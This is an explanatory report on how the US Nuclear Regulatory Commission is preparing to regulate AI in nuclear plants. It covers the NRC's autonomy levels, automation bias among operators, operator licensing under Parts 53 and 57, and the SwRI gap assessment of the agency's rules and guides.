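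In a related tabletop exercise, NRC staff and the Argonne and Sandia national laboratories work through a safety analysis and evaluation of monitoring based on machine learning. They presented early results in September 2025 and a draft report in March 2026. The exercise could supply part of the evaluation framework that the contractors' report was meant to propose by September 2025.

The NRC set up its AI committees early. The steering committee had a charter by mid-2023, and the agency has since put AI and data under one committee.

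The partnerships also began well, and the principles paper appeared about three months before its deadline. The next international project, with French and German bodies, covers language-processing software for regulators' own use. In the American part, the software classifies and analyses event reports. Regulators may well learn something about testing AI from this work, but it will not show what evidence a plant should provide for a program that diagnoses pumps.

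For its workforce goal, the NRC intended to run a skills survey, write a recruitment strategy and, by March 2027, produce a plan for keeping AI specialists. It admitted it might lack a strong presence in the AI community. The agency's AI pages of late 2026 give no figures for specialists hired or reviewers trained, so outsiders cannot judge its progress. The FY26 plan does include a good deal of training, mainly in using AI tools.

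The NRC's own use of AI was its lowest-priority goal in 2023, but now has a separate plan. The NRC originally justified this goal by arguing that people who have built and tested AI will review it better. Some of the work fits that argument closely. In *Investigation of Machine Learning Approaches for Condition Monitoring*, NRC staff (Villarreal, Matrachisia and colleagues, 2025) studied machine learning on recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core of a boiling water reactor. A reviewer with that experience would know where such a model tends to go wrong. Using a commercial language model to summarise meetings is much weaker preparation for reviewing AI.

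### The workshops

The NRC and the industry most often discuss AI in public at the NRC's workshops. The NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists seven since 2021, with two shorter symposia in March 2025 and March 2026. At the three workshops in 2021, speakers explained machine learning and described early projects. The 2023 and 2024 workshops covered what reviewers should look at in an AI system and where existing regulations might fall short.

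At the sixth workshop, on 24 September 2025, NRC staff and their partners reported on regulatory gaps and the tabletop exercise, and Vivek Agarwal of Idaho National Laboratory spoke about autonomous operation of advanced reactors. Fox showed how Nuclearn automates parts of the 50.59 review. Other sessions covered the NRC's own tools, including AI for reviewing applications to raise a plant's power.

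For the seventh, on 15 September 2026, the NRC advertised an update on its "AI maturity journey", its plans for regulatory readiness, and new work in the industry. The programme it posted in August named only the opening speaker, Caroline Carusone, the new chief AI officer, and marked every other presentation "TBD". The NRC announced no guidance at the event, and afterwards described the day in one sentence as a discussion of internal uses that streamline its operations and of progress on "regulatory and technical considerations" for the industry.

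### An agency under orders to move faster

AI is a small part of what the NRC has had to deal with since 2025. Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, requires the agency to rewrite its regulations and to decide on new reactors within 18 months. *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) compares that limit with the seven years and 500 million dollars that the small-reactor developer NuScale spent around 2020. During the federal government shutdown in autumn 2025, the NRC kept working on the order along with critical health and safety activities. The order also called for a reorganisation and staff cuts, though it allowed the offices that license new reactors to grow.

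These pressures help explain why the agency has put so much effort into its own AI tools. Reviewers must work faster to finish a review in 18 months, and software that finds precedents and drafts text can save them some time. The deadline also makes it more urgent to settle in advance what evidence an AI system needs, but that work saves no time until an application arrives.

The rule overhaul has so far run separately from the planning for AI. When a researcher at Idaho National Laboratory asked in 2022 how the AI plan related to Part 53, the NRC answered that it had not considered the draft rules when it developed the plan. The July 2026 package would affect AI through general provisions, such as its looser tests for plant changes and new methods of analysis. The agency's AI pages of November 2026 list no rulemaking on AI, consistent with the working group's advice. The NRC may be right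 that guidance is enough, but if it later finds that AI needs a regulation, it will have to start a separate rulemaking, even though it is reopening much of its rulebook now.

### Prudent or late?

One defense of the NRC's pace is that the agency prepared before it had to. It published its plan in 2023, and the accounts of plant AI available in late 2026 identify no approved machine learning system in a safety-related role. Detailed rules written in 2023 would have covered that year's models and might have imposed the useless checks that Golchert feared. Even without such rules, the agency has experience evaluating machine learning, and Dennis reported that early meetings with applicants and the exchange of draft reports had worked well. On this view, the NRC should learn from the first real cases and then write guidance for the kinds of AI that companies actually want.

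Critics can argue that the NRC has moved too slowly. In 2023 it expected regulated uses of AI "in the next few years", and in June 2025 *NRC and Artificial Intelligence* (Hall and Bales, 2025) still described them as "coming soon". Meanwhile, most American reactors adopted AI products that required no application. The agency has spent more than three years on studies, several of its planned reports are missing from its public list, and the step that would help a licensee most still has no date. The delay may also be self-reinforcing, because companies hesitate to propose a regulated use when they don't know what evidence the NRC will accept, and the NRC waits for proposals before it decides.

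The defence is convincing for condition monitoring, where the agency has studied the technology in detail and mistakes usually leave other protections in place. It is weaker for AI that needs no approval, because the NRC will never receive an application that makes it form a view. Inspectors need instructions for such AI now, and the agency has promised only to consider providing them.

The timing looks worst for autonomous operation. If a developer applied in January 2027 to build a reactor run partly by trained software, an 18-month limit would require the NRC to decide by about July 2028. The contractor's report on how strictly to treat such software was not due until December 2026, and the NRC expected that any guidance based on it might come after September 2027. The reviewers would probably have to work out their criteria during the review, after the developer had designed the control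 system.

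## What do the NRC's autonomy levels mean?

The NRC's 2023 strategic plan includes a table that sorts uses of AI in nuclear plants into five autonomy levels. The NRC calls the levels "notional", meaning they illustrate a range of possible uses and impose no requirements. It expects that higher levels may need closer scrutiny because they rely less on people to intervene.

| Level | Who decides | What the AI does | Could it affect plant safety, security or control? |
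|---|---|---|---|
| 0: AI not used | No AI involved | Nothing | No |
| 1: Insight | A person, with a machine's help | Optimisation, operational guidance or automation of business processes | No |
| 2: Collaboration | A person, with a machine's recommendation | Makes recommendations, which a person vets and carries out | Yes |
| 3: Operation | A machine, under a person's supervision | Makes decisions and conducts operations | Yes |
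| 4: Fully autonomous | A machine | Operates, controls and adapts without relying on human intervention or oversight | Yes |

The NRC's levels differ in who makes the decisions and whether the AI could affect the plant's safety, security or control. A person decides at both Level 1 and Level 2, but at Level 2, unlike Level 1, bad advice from the AI could affect the plant. At Level 3 the AI makes the decisions under human supervision, and at Level 4 it no longer needs supervision.

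### Feedwater at each level

In a pressurised water reactor, pumps send feedwater into the steam generators, where heat from the reactor turns it into steam for the turbine. With too little feedwater, a steam generator can dry out and stop cooling the reactor. Too much feedwater can push water into the steam pipes. It also cools the water returning to the reactor, which tends to raise the reactor's power.

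At Level 0, a conventional controller measures the water level and the flows in and out, then moves a valve according to a formula that an engineer chose. Operators don't adjust the valve during normal operation, but the controller doesn't use AI.

At Level 1, a trained model detects from pump records that one feedwater pump uses more electricity than an identical pump for the same flow. Engineers use the finding to estimate what an overhaul would save. The plant still controls the flow in the same way.

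At Level 2, the model predicts that the water level will fall during a planned power change and recommends 3% more flow. The operator checks this against the instruments and the procedure, then increases the flow or decides not to.

At Level 3, the model moves the valve itself. The operator watches and can switch back to the conventional controller.

At Level 4, the model controls the flow in all conditions, including after a pump fails, and adjusts as the equipment wears. The plant's design does not rely on human monitoring.

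The same model could do the job at Levels 2, 3 and 4. The level depends on whether the model's output goes to a screen or to a valve, and on what the operator does about it. A level therefore describes how a plant uses the software, not the software itself, so a supplier alone cannot determine a product's level.

### Problems with the scale

The scale combines autonomy and consequence in a single level, which makes some systems hard to place. A program that reorders office supplies without asking anyone decides alone, as at Level 4, but cannot affect the plant's safety. It fits best at Level 1, which includes business process automation, even though that level's heading describes a person making the decision. The scale also puts advice about emergency cooling and advice about a minor pump together at Level 2 if both could affect safety. The US, Canadian and British regulators avoided this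 problem in their 2024 principles paper by putting consequence and autonomy on separate axes of a grid.

The boundary between Levels 1 and 2 depends on the word "could". Fox of Nuclearn objected to that word when the NRC consulted on its draft. The NRC's *Draft Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan Public Comment Table* records that he already had a product running at what he considered Level 1. But a program that sorts problem reports belongs at Level 2, because a wrong rating could leave a safety-related pump unrepaired.

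Ross Moore of Oklo, a company developing small reactors, thought that Level 4 mixed AI with automation, which the NRC already had rules for. The NRC replied that Level 4 covers only AI, and left the table unchanged. Under that definition, a reactor that ran itself entirely by fixed rules would be at Level 0, so a plant's level doesn't indicate how many people it needs. It is also unclear which level applies to a trained model that runs without human supervision but doesn't keep learning after it is installed, because the description of Level 4 includes "intelligent adaptation".

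The levels have no legal force, so these faults matter less than they otherwise would. In its replies, the NRC described the table as a high-level characterisation that might evolve. It also added a promise to the plan to consider "multiple criteria" when deciding how closely to regulate each level, but left the details to the contractor's report on autonomous operation. It is unclear whether the NRC has revised the levels or applied them to a particular product since 2023.

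### Does the operator really check the advice?

Level 2 differs from Level 3 only if the operator checks the system's recommendations. An operator who approves them without checking is carrying out the system's decisions, even though it is still documented as advisory.

People tend to check less when they work with automated advice, which researchers call automation bias. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026), written for the Breakthrough Institute, a research organisation in Washington, reviews the evidence. The bias leads to two main kinds of error. An operator may overlook a problem because the system raised no alert, or may follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. In the feedwater example, the operator might miss a falling water level because the model gave no alert, or might raise the flow when the gauges showed that the steam generator was already full.

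Most of the numbers come from medicine. In a randomised study, clinicians in 13 US states diagnosed patients from written cases. Advice from an accurate AI model raised their accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while advice from a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. The harm from biased advice was thus about 2.6 to 3.9 times the benefit of accurate advice. When explanations were added to the biased advice, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline, and the improvement was not statistically significant. In another experiment, researchers deliberately made a program for reading electrocardiograms inaccurate, and the accuracy of the junior doctors using it fell from 57% to 48%. Across several studies, in 6% to 11% of cases, clinicians switched from a right answer to a wrong one after seeing automated advice.

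The aviation study used a setting closer to a control room. Before a session in a realistic cockpit simulator, pilots said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert. When they met such an alert in the simulator, they complied with it. Stein doesn't report how many pilots complied, so the study shows that stated intentions are a poor guide to behavior, but not how common the problem is.

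Over-reliance can grow as a system performs well, because users learn that checking rarely finds errors. In a hypothetical example, a feedwater model makes 1,000 recommendations a year and gets 95% of them right. An alert operator who catches 45 of the 50 errors misses five. A better model that gets 99% right makes only ten errors, but an operator who has stopped checking closely and catches only two of them misses eight. A regulator therefore can't judge a Level 2 system by the model's accuracy alone.

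Skills also fade when people do not use them. Stein cites the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, when ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew did not carry out the manual recovery needed, but warns against blaming automation bias alone. The review has less evidence on skill loss than on over-reliance, and no measurements of how quickly operators lose the ability to take over.

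Stein was writing about experts who review safety documents, and none of these experiments took place in a reactor control room. Nuclear operators have written procedures, simulator training and the rest of the crew to help them, with the automatic trip as a backup. But pilots also have procedures and simulators, and experts in the medical studies still made these errors, though less often than novices. Working in a crew may also help less than it appears to, since teams in one set of experiments did no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag.

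Ian Davis of the reactor developer X-energy gave the NRC a reason to let AI do more. He pointed out that INPO regularly reports on events that operators caused, and said AI might prevent some of them by partly removing people from the process. He wanted the agency to measure how far it could trust both the person and the AI. It seems to me that any comparison should do this, since a person who checks the AI poorly adds little protection, and operators without AI advice also make mistakes. The NRC replied only that it would consider the trustworthiness of AI in its later framework.

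### Keeping Level 2 from becoming Level 3

Dan Solitz, a member of the public, told the NRC how this kind of change happens in an ordinary factory. At a particle board plant, an operator checked that a press was clear before closing it. Managers worked out that they could press two or three more loads a day by relying on relays instead. Solitz's own plant kept the check, but another dropped it, and watching the press there made Solitz "very nervous". A nuclear plant using AI would have the same motive to hurry or skip a check that almost always confirms the machine's answer.

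Stein recommends independent verification, a clear display of the model's uncertainty and limits, links to the underlying evidence, and regular exercises without the tool. In a control room, operators could record their own judgement of the right feedwater flow before they see the model's, and run the system by hand at set intervals. Making named people responsible also helps. In experiments, people who felt personally accountable made fewer errors of both kinds, while merely following a procedure gave less protection.

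Pilots who experience deliberate faults in the automation during training become less prone to over-reliance than pilots who only hear that faults are possible, though the bias does not disappear. A plant could likewise feed wrong recommendations into simulator sessions and count how many the crew caught. The NRC could use that count as a direct measure of whether a system was still at Level 2, and a falling count would show that it was moving towards Level 3.

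Since no training removes the bias, a licensee should also analyse what would happen if the crew accepted the model's worst possible advice. If the conventional protection systems would still keep the reactor safe, poor vetting of that advice is mainly a commercial problem. If not, the plant is relying on the operator's scepticism as a layer of defence and needs evidence that it works.

### Which levels the operator rules allow

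The levels are not binding, but licensees must still follow the rules on who may run a reactor. For existing plants, those rules are in 10 CFR 50.54 and Part 55.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| 50.54(i) | Only a licensed operator may manipulate the controls, with exceptions such as trainees |
| 50.54(j) | Anyone operating other equipment that may affect reactivity or power needs the knowledge and consent of the operator at the controls |
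| 50.54(k) | A licensed operator must be at the controls whenever the reactor is running |
| 50.54(m) | Each shift needs a minimum number of operators and senior operators |
| Part 55 | Anyone who manipulates the controls, or directs a licensed operator's work, needs a licence |

These rules were written for human operators. Part 55 applies to "any individual who manipulates the controls", and its licence conditions cover, among other things, operators who have not been actively doing the job. A program cannot sit the examination or hold the licence. However, the rules do not state plainly whether software may move a control while a licensed person watches.

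Levels 1 and 2 raise no difficulty here, since the operator receives information or advice but still takes the action. A Level 2 system would come closer to the limit if the crew had to follow its recommendations, because anyone who directs the work of licensed operators must also be licensed.

At Level 3, which rule applies depends on the equipment the model controls. A feedwater valve affects the reactor's power only indirectly, so it probably falls under 50.54(j). A licensee could argue that the operator consents to the model's adjustments by switching it on, much as operators already leave the valve to a conventional controller. Control rods change reactivity directly, so 50.54(i) applies to them. The licensee might argue that this rule does not restrict software because "anyone" in it means a person.

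The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) states that the existing 50.54 does not permit load following, which it defines as a plant automatically changing its output in response to instructions or signals from outside. The NRC therefore reads 50.54 as restricting at least some automatic changes of power. But the objection to load following concerns signals from outside the plant, so it does not settle whether a trained model inside the plant may move the control rods while an operator watches.

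A Level 4 feedwater system in a fully staffed plant would not obviously break the staffing rules, because 50.54(k) and (m) require someone at the controls of a reactor but do not require every function in the plant to depend on the people there. The reactor trip, for example, already works whether or not anyone is watching. The feedwater system would still have to pass the 50.59 review and meet the requirements for its equipment, and some NRC guides also imply that a person acts by hand.

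| Level | Position under 50.54 and Part 55 |
|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed |
| 2 | Allowed if licensed operators still decide and act |
| 3 | Arguable for equipment such as feedwater valves, doubtful for the controls themselves |
| 4 | No unattended reactor; no express ban on a single unsupervised function in a staffed plant |

### Fewer operators under Part 53

Developers of new plants can apply under Part 53 or the older rules, according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*. Under the older rules, a small plant needs an exemption to have a different number of operators than the rules specify. Part 53 lets it set staffing by analysis, as K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains. Once the NRC approves the staffing plan, the licensee must follow it.

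Part 53 also divides plants by whether operators must act to limit the consequences of an accident. If they must, the plant is an "interaction-dependent-mitigation facility" and needs individually licensed operators, with senior operators to supervise them. If they don't have to, it is a "self-reliant-mitigation facility" and can use generally licensed reactor operators. The eCFR's *Generally licensed reactor operators* grants a general licence, with no application to the NRC, to anyone whose job at such a plant may involve the controls, provided they observe the licence's restrictions.

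Part 53 also changes the rule for equipment such as feedwater valves. Instead of the consent required by 50.54(j), it requires a suitably licensed person to monitor plant conditions while the equipment operates. This fits Level 3 better, because a person can monitor a model that makes hundreds of small adjustments but can hardly consent to each one. For the controls themselves, Part 53 keeps the older wording, which forbids the licensee to let "anyone" but a licensed operator manipulate them.

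### Remote and autonomous reactors under Part 57

In May 2026 the NRC proposed going further for the smallest reactors by adding a new Part 57. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework* reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh said the rule was for reactors of 100 megawatts of electricity or less. The formal limits are on radiation dose and nuclear material, not output. An applicant would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem (10 millisieverts), and the reactor could hold at most 10 metric tons of uranium, thorium and plutonium.

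Beveridge & Diamond's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* describes a proposal that would allow remote monitoring, remote operation and autonomous operation. POWER Magazine reported that one licensed operator might oversee a whole fleet of reactors. The NRC also envisioned sites with no workers. If such a site used more highly enriched fuel than today's plants, the licensee would have to inventory its nuclear material at least every six months instead of every 12.

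Part 57 would classify a plant as "operator-dependent" if a person had to act to keep an accident within the dose limit, and as "operator-independent" if nobody did. Operator-independent plants could use generally licensed operators. The NRC would approve the company's examination programme for them but would not run the examinations, and it would drop the medical requirement. The company would report their names once a year.

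Even at an operator-independent plant, people would have to be able to start a manual shutdown immediately, and in an emergency they could depart from the plant's licence conditions to protect the public. The NRC justifies allowing such departures by saying that it "cannot predict every possible scenario". That is a good reason to keep a competent person available, but that person's skills could fade, because the NRC expects that at some of these plants very long periods may pass before anyone needs to move the controls by hand. It would require each company to run a programme that keeps operators proficient, but would let the company design much of it.

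Part 57 would permit autonomy where a reactor's physical design limits the harm that any operator, human or machine, could cause, regardless of which of the five AI levels applies. A microreactor that ran itself by fixed rules would be at Level 0, yet it could qualify as operator-independent and run without staff on site. A large reactor with an AI controller under constant supervision would be at Level 3 and would still need a full crew. Physical design is a sounder basis for autonomy than a model's past performance, but this approach offers little to the existing fleet, whose reactors are too large to qualify.

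The dose limit also does not establish that one person can supervise many reactors at once, or that this person can notice when the same faulty update has reached all of them. The NRC asked commenters whether it should allow remote and autonomous operation at all, and what further safeguards or guidance either would need.

Comments on the proposed Part 57 closed on 15 June 2026. Executive Order 14300 set a 23 November deadline for the final rule, but the NRC had published the proposal about two months late. A 28 October report by gHale implies that Part 57 was still a proposal then, and it is unclear whether the NRC met the November deadline. Until a final rule takes effect, a developer who wants to run a microreactor remotely has to apply under Part 53 or seek exemptions from the older rules.

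## Do the existing US nuclear rules already cover AI?

The operator rules are a small part of what the NRC requires of a plant. Most of its other requirements were also written when people, pumps and conventional software did the work. In June 2023 the NRC began checking how well its rules and guides would apply if AI did some of that work.

The agency gave the task to the Southwest Research Institute, a contract research organisation in Texas. Its report, *Regulatory Framework Gap Assessment for the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Applications*, came out in October 2024 and covered the NRC's regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides. According to the NRC's summary, the framework is "generally sufficient" to accommodate AI, though more guidance may help in some areas. This is a fair answer to whether the rules permit AI, but it is more doubtful whether a reviewer could use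 them to judge an AI system.

### How SwRI looked for gaps

SwRI started with the regulatory guides because they were "frequently more detailed than regulations", as Nuclear Engineering International quotes the report. Its analysts asked three questions about each guide:

1. Could anyone use AI for the work that the guide covers?
2. Is the guide flexible enough to allow this?
3. Does the guide offer enough help in evaluating the AI?

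For a hypothetical guide on inspecting pipe welds with ultrasound, the answer to the first question is yes, because a trained model can look for cracks in the signals. The guide fails the second question if it requires a qualified examiner to interpret every signal. If it accepts any proven method but explains only how to test human examiners, it passes the second question and fails the third.

The analysts found potential gaps in 71 guides and sorted them into eight categories. They then used these gaps to look for conflicts between the regulations and the use of AI.

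At most 14% of the guides had a potential gap, but this figure doesn't measure how much of a plant's work is affected. The 500 guides cover all of the NRC's programmes, including subjects where AI may have little use, and a single guide on testing can apply to thousands of tasks a year.

### Guides that assume a person

Five of the eight categories exist because the guides assume that people will do the work, or at least be present.

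SwRI called the first category *implied manual actions*. A guide may describe an operator closing a valve after an alarm, though it was not written to rule out a machine. An AI system that closed the valve itself would depart from the guide even if it acted sooner than the operator would have.

*Periodic testing, monitoring and reporting* has the same problem with routine checks, and it contains more guides than any other category. According to Iyengar, NRC staff are investigating whether condition monitoring could replace quarterly tests of check valves, which let water flow in only one direction. In a report for the NRC, Idaho National Laboratory (2025) examined how a plant might use sensors, machine learning and physics-based models to meet the testing requirements for safety-related equipment. A model that monitors a valve continuously has no test date and no technician to sign the result,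 so a guide written for scheduled tests suits it poorly.

The *radiation safety support* category covers the work of radiation protection staff. A language model could track federal and state rules, follow monitoring programmes, recommend actions and write reports. But the guides imply that only certified professionals may do certain tasks. This restriction reflects the NRC's underlying requirements, so rewording the guides would not be enough to let AI do those tasks. Dennis (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Preparedness*, reported that the Conference of Radiation Control Program Directors, which represents state officials, had formed a working group on AI in radiation protection and expected to have recommendations that spring.

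Another category concerns *training and human factors*, meaning how people and equipment work together. If AI controlled the feedwater, operators might no longer need to train for that task, or they might need more practice because they would take over only when something went wrong. SwRI found it unclear whether training should cover only the controls that people operate, and whether AI systems should have a switch that returns control to the operators. The two questions are best answered together, because the switch is of little use to operators who have never practised running the system manually.

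The last of the five is *habitability under autonomous operation*. Several guides describe how to keep radiation low and the air breathable in a control room during an accident. If AI ran the plant and nobody was in the room, the NRC could refocus this guidance on protecting equipment. The existing methods generally protect critical equipment too, so a plant that kept following them would mostly risk overspending.

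### Guides that leave AI hard to judge

In the other three categories, the difficulty is what evidence to ask for.

*Special computations* are calculations that an engineer might give to a trained model, particularly where there is a large database to train it on. For example, engineers need to predict the critical heat flux, the rate of heat flow at which a layer of steam forms on the fuel and the water stops cooling it properly. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body, has run a benchmark of machine learning for this prediction. Jean-Marie Le Corre of Westinghouse presented the first results at the NRC's September 2025 workshop, according to the NRC's programme.

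SwRI judged the guidance generally insufficient for evaluating AI computations. The usual check is to set some data aside, fit the model to the rest, and confirm that the error is about the same on both. But if all the data came from tests at moderate pressure, both errors could be small and the model could still be badly wrong at high pressure. SwRI wanted AI practitioners to recommend further checks, which the NRC could then put into general guidance.

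Guides on *preoperational and initial testing* recommend which systems a plant should test before it starts up. These lists can omit AI because nobody expected it when writing them. SwRI expected any AI in a safety system to need full testing, including tests of what happens when the software malfunctions. It wanted thorough cybersecurity tests for all AI systems, even those with no safety function.

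For *safety-related software*, SwRI found the guides on development, control and procurement as adequate for AI as for other software, though they might need a supplement. That verdict is generous, because a developer could follow a conventional software guide fully and still train the model on poor data. The practices in the guides, such as controlling versions and documenting tests, are useful for AI too, but SwRI also pointed out that machine learning raises questions about whether the data are sufficient, accurate and representative of the plant's different conditions.

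### Why the regulations mostly passed

The regulations had fewer problems than the guides because they are less specific. Most require the licensee to get a task done without specifying that a person must do it. If a regulation requires a pump test, for instance, the licensee can comply whether a technician or a program starts the pump and reads the gauge.

Most regulations also leave the method of calculation open. A licensee may have to show that a pipe will survive an earthquake, but it can usually choose how to calculate the stress. The Oak Ridge *Status Report on Regulatory Criteria* found that the framework did not explicitly address AI or autonomous control, but that AI has to run on a digital platform, and the NRC already has requirements for digital platforms. Using AI to design equipment or set technical specifications would bring in additional requirements.

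SwRI found two kinds of exception. Some regulations explicitly or implicitly give a task to people, as 10 CFR 50.54 does with the reactor controls. Others call for physics-based models with particular attributes for two types of calculation.

The first type models the emergency core cooling system. After a large pipe break, this system must flood the core quickly enough to keep the metal tubes around the fuel below 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C). Power reactors have produced almost no records of such accidents, so a purely data-driven model would have to learn from experiments and simulations. The patterns it learned may not hold in untested conditions, where physical laws such as the conservation of energy still apply.

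The second type models fracture toughness, which is steel's resistance to crack growth. A reactor vessel has no backup, and decades of neutron bombardment make it more brittle. A sudden flow of cold water during an emergency could then extend a crack in it.

It makes sense to be strict here, because data from real accidents are scarce and a mistake could be very serious. Hybrid models will be harder to judge. A developer might train a neural network to imitate an approved physics program that takes hours to run, or use machine learning to correct one term in a physical equation. Both would be based partly on physics, and the NRC would have to decide whether that was enough.

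### The six recommendations

SwRI could have proposed a paragraph on AI for each of the 71 guides. It thought that new guides on the issues they had in common would be more practical. Dennis lists its six recommendations, four of which call for guidance:

- the quality of data for AI and machine learning;
- systematic testing and documentation that cover rare events;
- fail-safe design and the detection of failures, for AI in safety systems;
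- testing and documentation for AI computations and predictions.

The fifth was to examine how other federal agencies deal with AI, and the sixth was to run a pilot programme on AI that the nuclear industry is likely to use.

SwRI's advice on fail-safe design is its most specific. Engineers can build a conventional shutdown circuit so that a loss of power trips the reactor, which makes the failure obvious and safe. A trained model, however, can fail by producing a plausible wrong number while everything appears to be working. SwRI therefore wanted AI systems to detect input very different from their development data, identify anomalous outputs, and have some means of correcting errors or stopping them from spreading.

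Lamb's *Summary of the September 17, 2024, Public Workshop* names the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the Federal Aviation Administration as possible sources of ideas. Medicine may have the more useful precedent. Dennis's March 2025 slides refer to principles on machine learning in medical devices that the FDA published with the Canadian and British authorities. One set concerns "predetermined change control plans", in which a manufacturer describes in advance how it will modify a model and check each change. In a nuclear plant, such a plan could ease the problem of retraining, because the NRC could approve the procedure once instead of reviewing every new version. The NRC's July 2026 proposal on methods of analysis would work in a similar way.

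The pilot programme appealed to companies. At the 2024 workshop, which drew about 430 people from 12 countries, industry participants asked the NRC to consider "regulatory sandboxes" where companies and the regulator could work through the use of AI in safety-related applications. The tabletop exercise with Argonne and Sandia is similar, but its participants reviewed a mock application, and no licensee depended on the outcome.

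### Nine options for guidance

An NRC working group took up the recommendations and considered nine ways to act on them, which Dennis presented in September 2025.

| Option | What it would involve | Working group's view |
|---|---|---|
| NUREG report | Publishing a technical report, with no binding force | Preferred |
| Research information letter | Passing research findings to the staff who license and inspect | Preferred |
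| Interim staff guidance | Giving reviewers instructions until permanent guidance is ready | Preferred |
| Staff desk guide | Writing a working aid for NRC employees | Preferred |
| Universal AI regulatory guide | Describing acceptable methods for AI in a single guide | Preferred |
| Revising existing guides one by one | Amending each guide that has a gap | Less desirable |
| Relying on consensus AI standards | Using standards from professional bodies | Less desirable |
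| Status quo | Changing no regulation or guidance | Less desirable |
| New rulemaking | Writing binding requirements for AI | Less desirable |

For each of the four lowest-ranked options, the group cited only the known uses of AI in the nuclear sector and the maturity of the technology. SwRI's findings help explain the ranking. SwRI found few conflicts in the regulations, so a new rule would have had little to fix. Revising the guides separately could have meant 71 revisions, many of them covering the same points.

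Standards looked unpromising because existing ones did not readily address the gaps. They typically cover ethics, safety and transparency, and SwRI found it hard to draw practical guidance from them. For example, a standard that calls for "transparent" AI does not help a reviewer decide how many pump failures a training set should contain.

The low ranking of the status quo shows that NRC staff did not take the favourable finding on regulations as a reason to do nothing.

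The group departed from SwRI's advice on one point. SwRI wanted to begin with general guides on shared issues, but the group recommended that each subject area choose the document that suited it. A desk guide might suit inspectors, for example, but would not help someone develop a cybersecurity plan. The NRC would begin with the areas where AI will affect regulated activities, such as online monitoring and cybersecurity, and other parts of the agency could learn from the results.

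This approach should produce something useful sooner than a universal guide would. But several groups may each have to decide what counts as good data, and they may decide differently. A plant that used one model to detect failing pumps and spot cyberattacks could then face two sets of expectations for the same training data.

According to Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025), Dennis told a Washington policy event in February 2025 that the NRC was still deciding whether it needed a universal guide. Seven months later, a universal guide was one of five preferred options. Dennis said that a desk guide was the simplest of the five and that NRC staff could largely produce it themselves, while a regulatory guide was the most complex.

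### What has followed

As of November 2026, the NRC's AI pages listed no new AI guidance for licensees. The agency could have written a desk guide without listing it there, because desk guides are internal documents. But a company preparing an application faces something close to the status quo that the working group advised against.

Periodic testing has seen the most progress. At a meeting in May 2026, the NRC said it was developing guidance on OM-2, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers standard for testing components at nuclear facilities. Steven Unikewicz of the reactor developer TerraPower said the company hoped to use the standard at its Natrium plant in Kemmerer, Wyoming, and meet the testing requirements by monitoring equipment continuously. The company could monitor every valve, on site or remotely, and maintenance engineers would use the data to decide when to service each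 one. TerraPower hopes eventually to monitor nine units from one location.

The NRC plans to endorse OM-2 through Regulatory Guide 1.220. In the slides, Iyengar calls for "swift action" on such standards, with the agency settling its position before the standards body's final vote. The guide, which covers valve and pump testing, may therefore be the first new one to accommodate machine learning in a reactor.

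Such a guide could establish that continuous monitoring is an acceptable substitute for a scheduled test, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether a particular trained model was good enough. The framework the NRC is developing for that decision covers passive components such as pipes, but TerraPower's main safety-related components are valves that move.

Cybersecurity is the other area that the working group mentioned. In 2026 the NRC issued a final solicitation for a contract on the cybersecurity of AI and machine learning in operating and advanced reactors, as Washington Technology's *NRC seeks research foundation for AI regulation in nuclear plants* describes. The contractor is to:

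- make an inventory of how plants use AI or plan to use it;
- analyse the cybersecurity risks that AI creates and compare them with Regulatory Guide 5.71, the NRC's guide on cybersecurity, to find gaps;
- draft a framework and principles for assessing AI systems;
- write a report to help the NRC develop regulations and guidance.

AI gives attackers an additional target: the data used to train it. Someone who altered a pump model's training records could cause the model to classify a failing pump as healthy. The plant might then install the file exactly as its supplier sent it, so a check for tampering in transit would not detect the problem.

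The NRC capped the contract at $250,000, a small budget for a survey of the industry, a risk analysis and a draft framework. It reserved the contract for small businesses, and it is unclear whether it has chosen one. The inventory also suggests that the agency still lacks a good picture of how plants use AI. In the solicitation, the NRC wrote that AI would "potentially require new cybersecurity regulatory guidance". That fits its description of the existing framework as generally sufficient only if "generally" allows for a gap in how reactors are protected against attack.

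### Is "generally sufficient" right?

Steve Saunders, a communications analyst, argues in the Fierce Network opinion piece *Unregulated nuclear AI is here* that the NRC contradicts itself. Saunders says the agency considers its existing rules sufficient to manage AI while acknowledging that it has developed none specifically for AI. Saunders counts four US reactors where AI is already in live use. Two belong to Constellation, which uses AI to predict maintenance needs, optimise fuel cycles and monitor temperatures inside the core.

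A rule can cover a technology without mentioning it, so there is no contradiction. The requirements for digital equipment, for example, apply to AI. Calling the AI in these plants unregulated is also an overstatement, because the licensee remains responsible for safety and must put changes to the plant through the 50.59 review.

A better objection is that SwRI checked the regulations only for conflicts, whereas it asked whether the guides offered enough help to evaluate AI. A regulation could therefore pass without giving a reviewer any way to tell a good model from a bad one. SwRI had reason to divide the questions, since regulations often leave that job to guides, but it found most of the gaps in the guidance.

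Suppose a licensee asks the NRC to accept a model that diagnoses faults in a safety-related pump, in place of some of the pump's scheduled tests. The licensee reports 98% accuracy on 40,000 hours of data. The reviewer has to decide whether 40,000 hours is enough, how many real failures the data should include, and whether the licensee should test the model again with a broken sensor. If no guide covers these questions, one reviewer might accept the application while another asks for an extra year of data, and both could defend their decisions under the same regulation.

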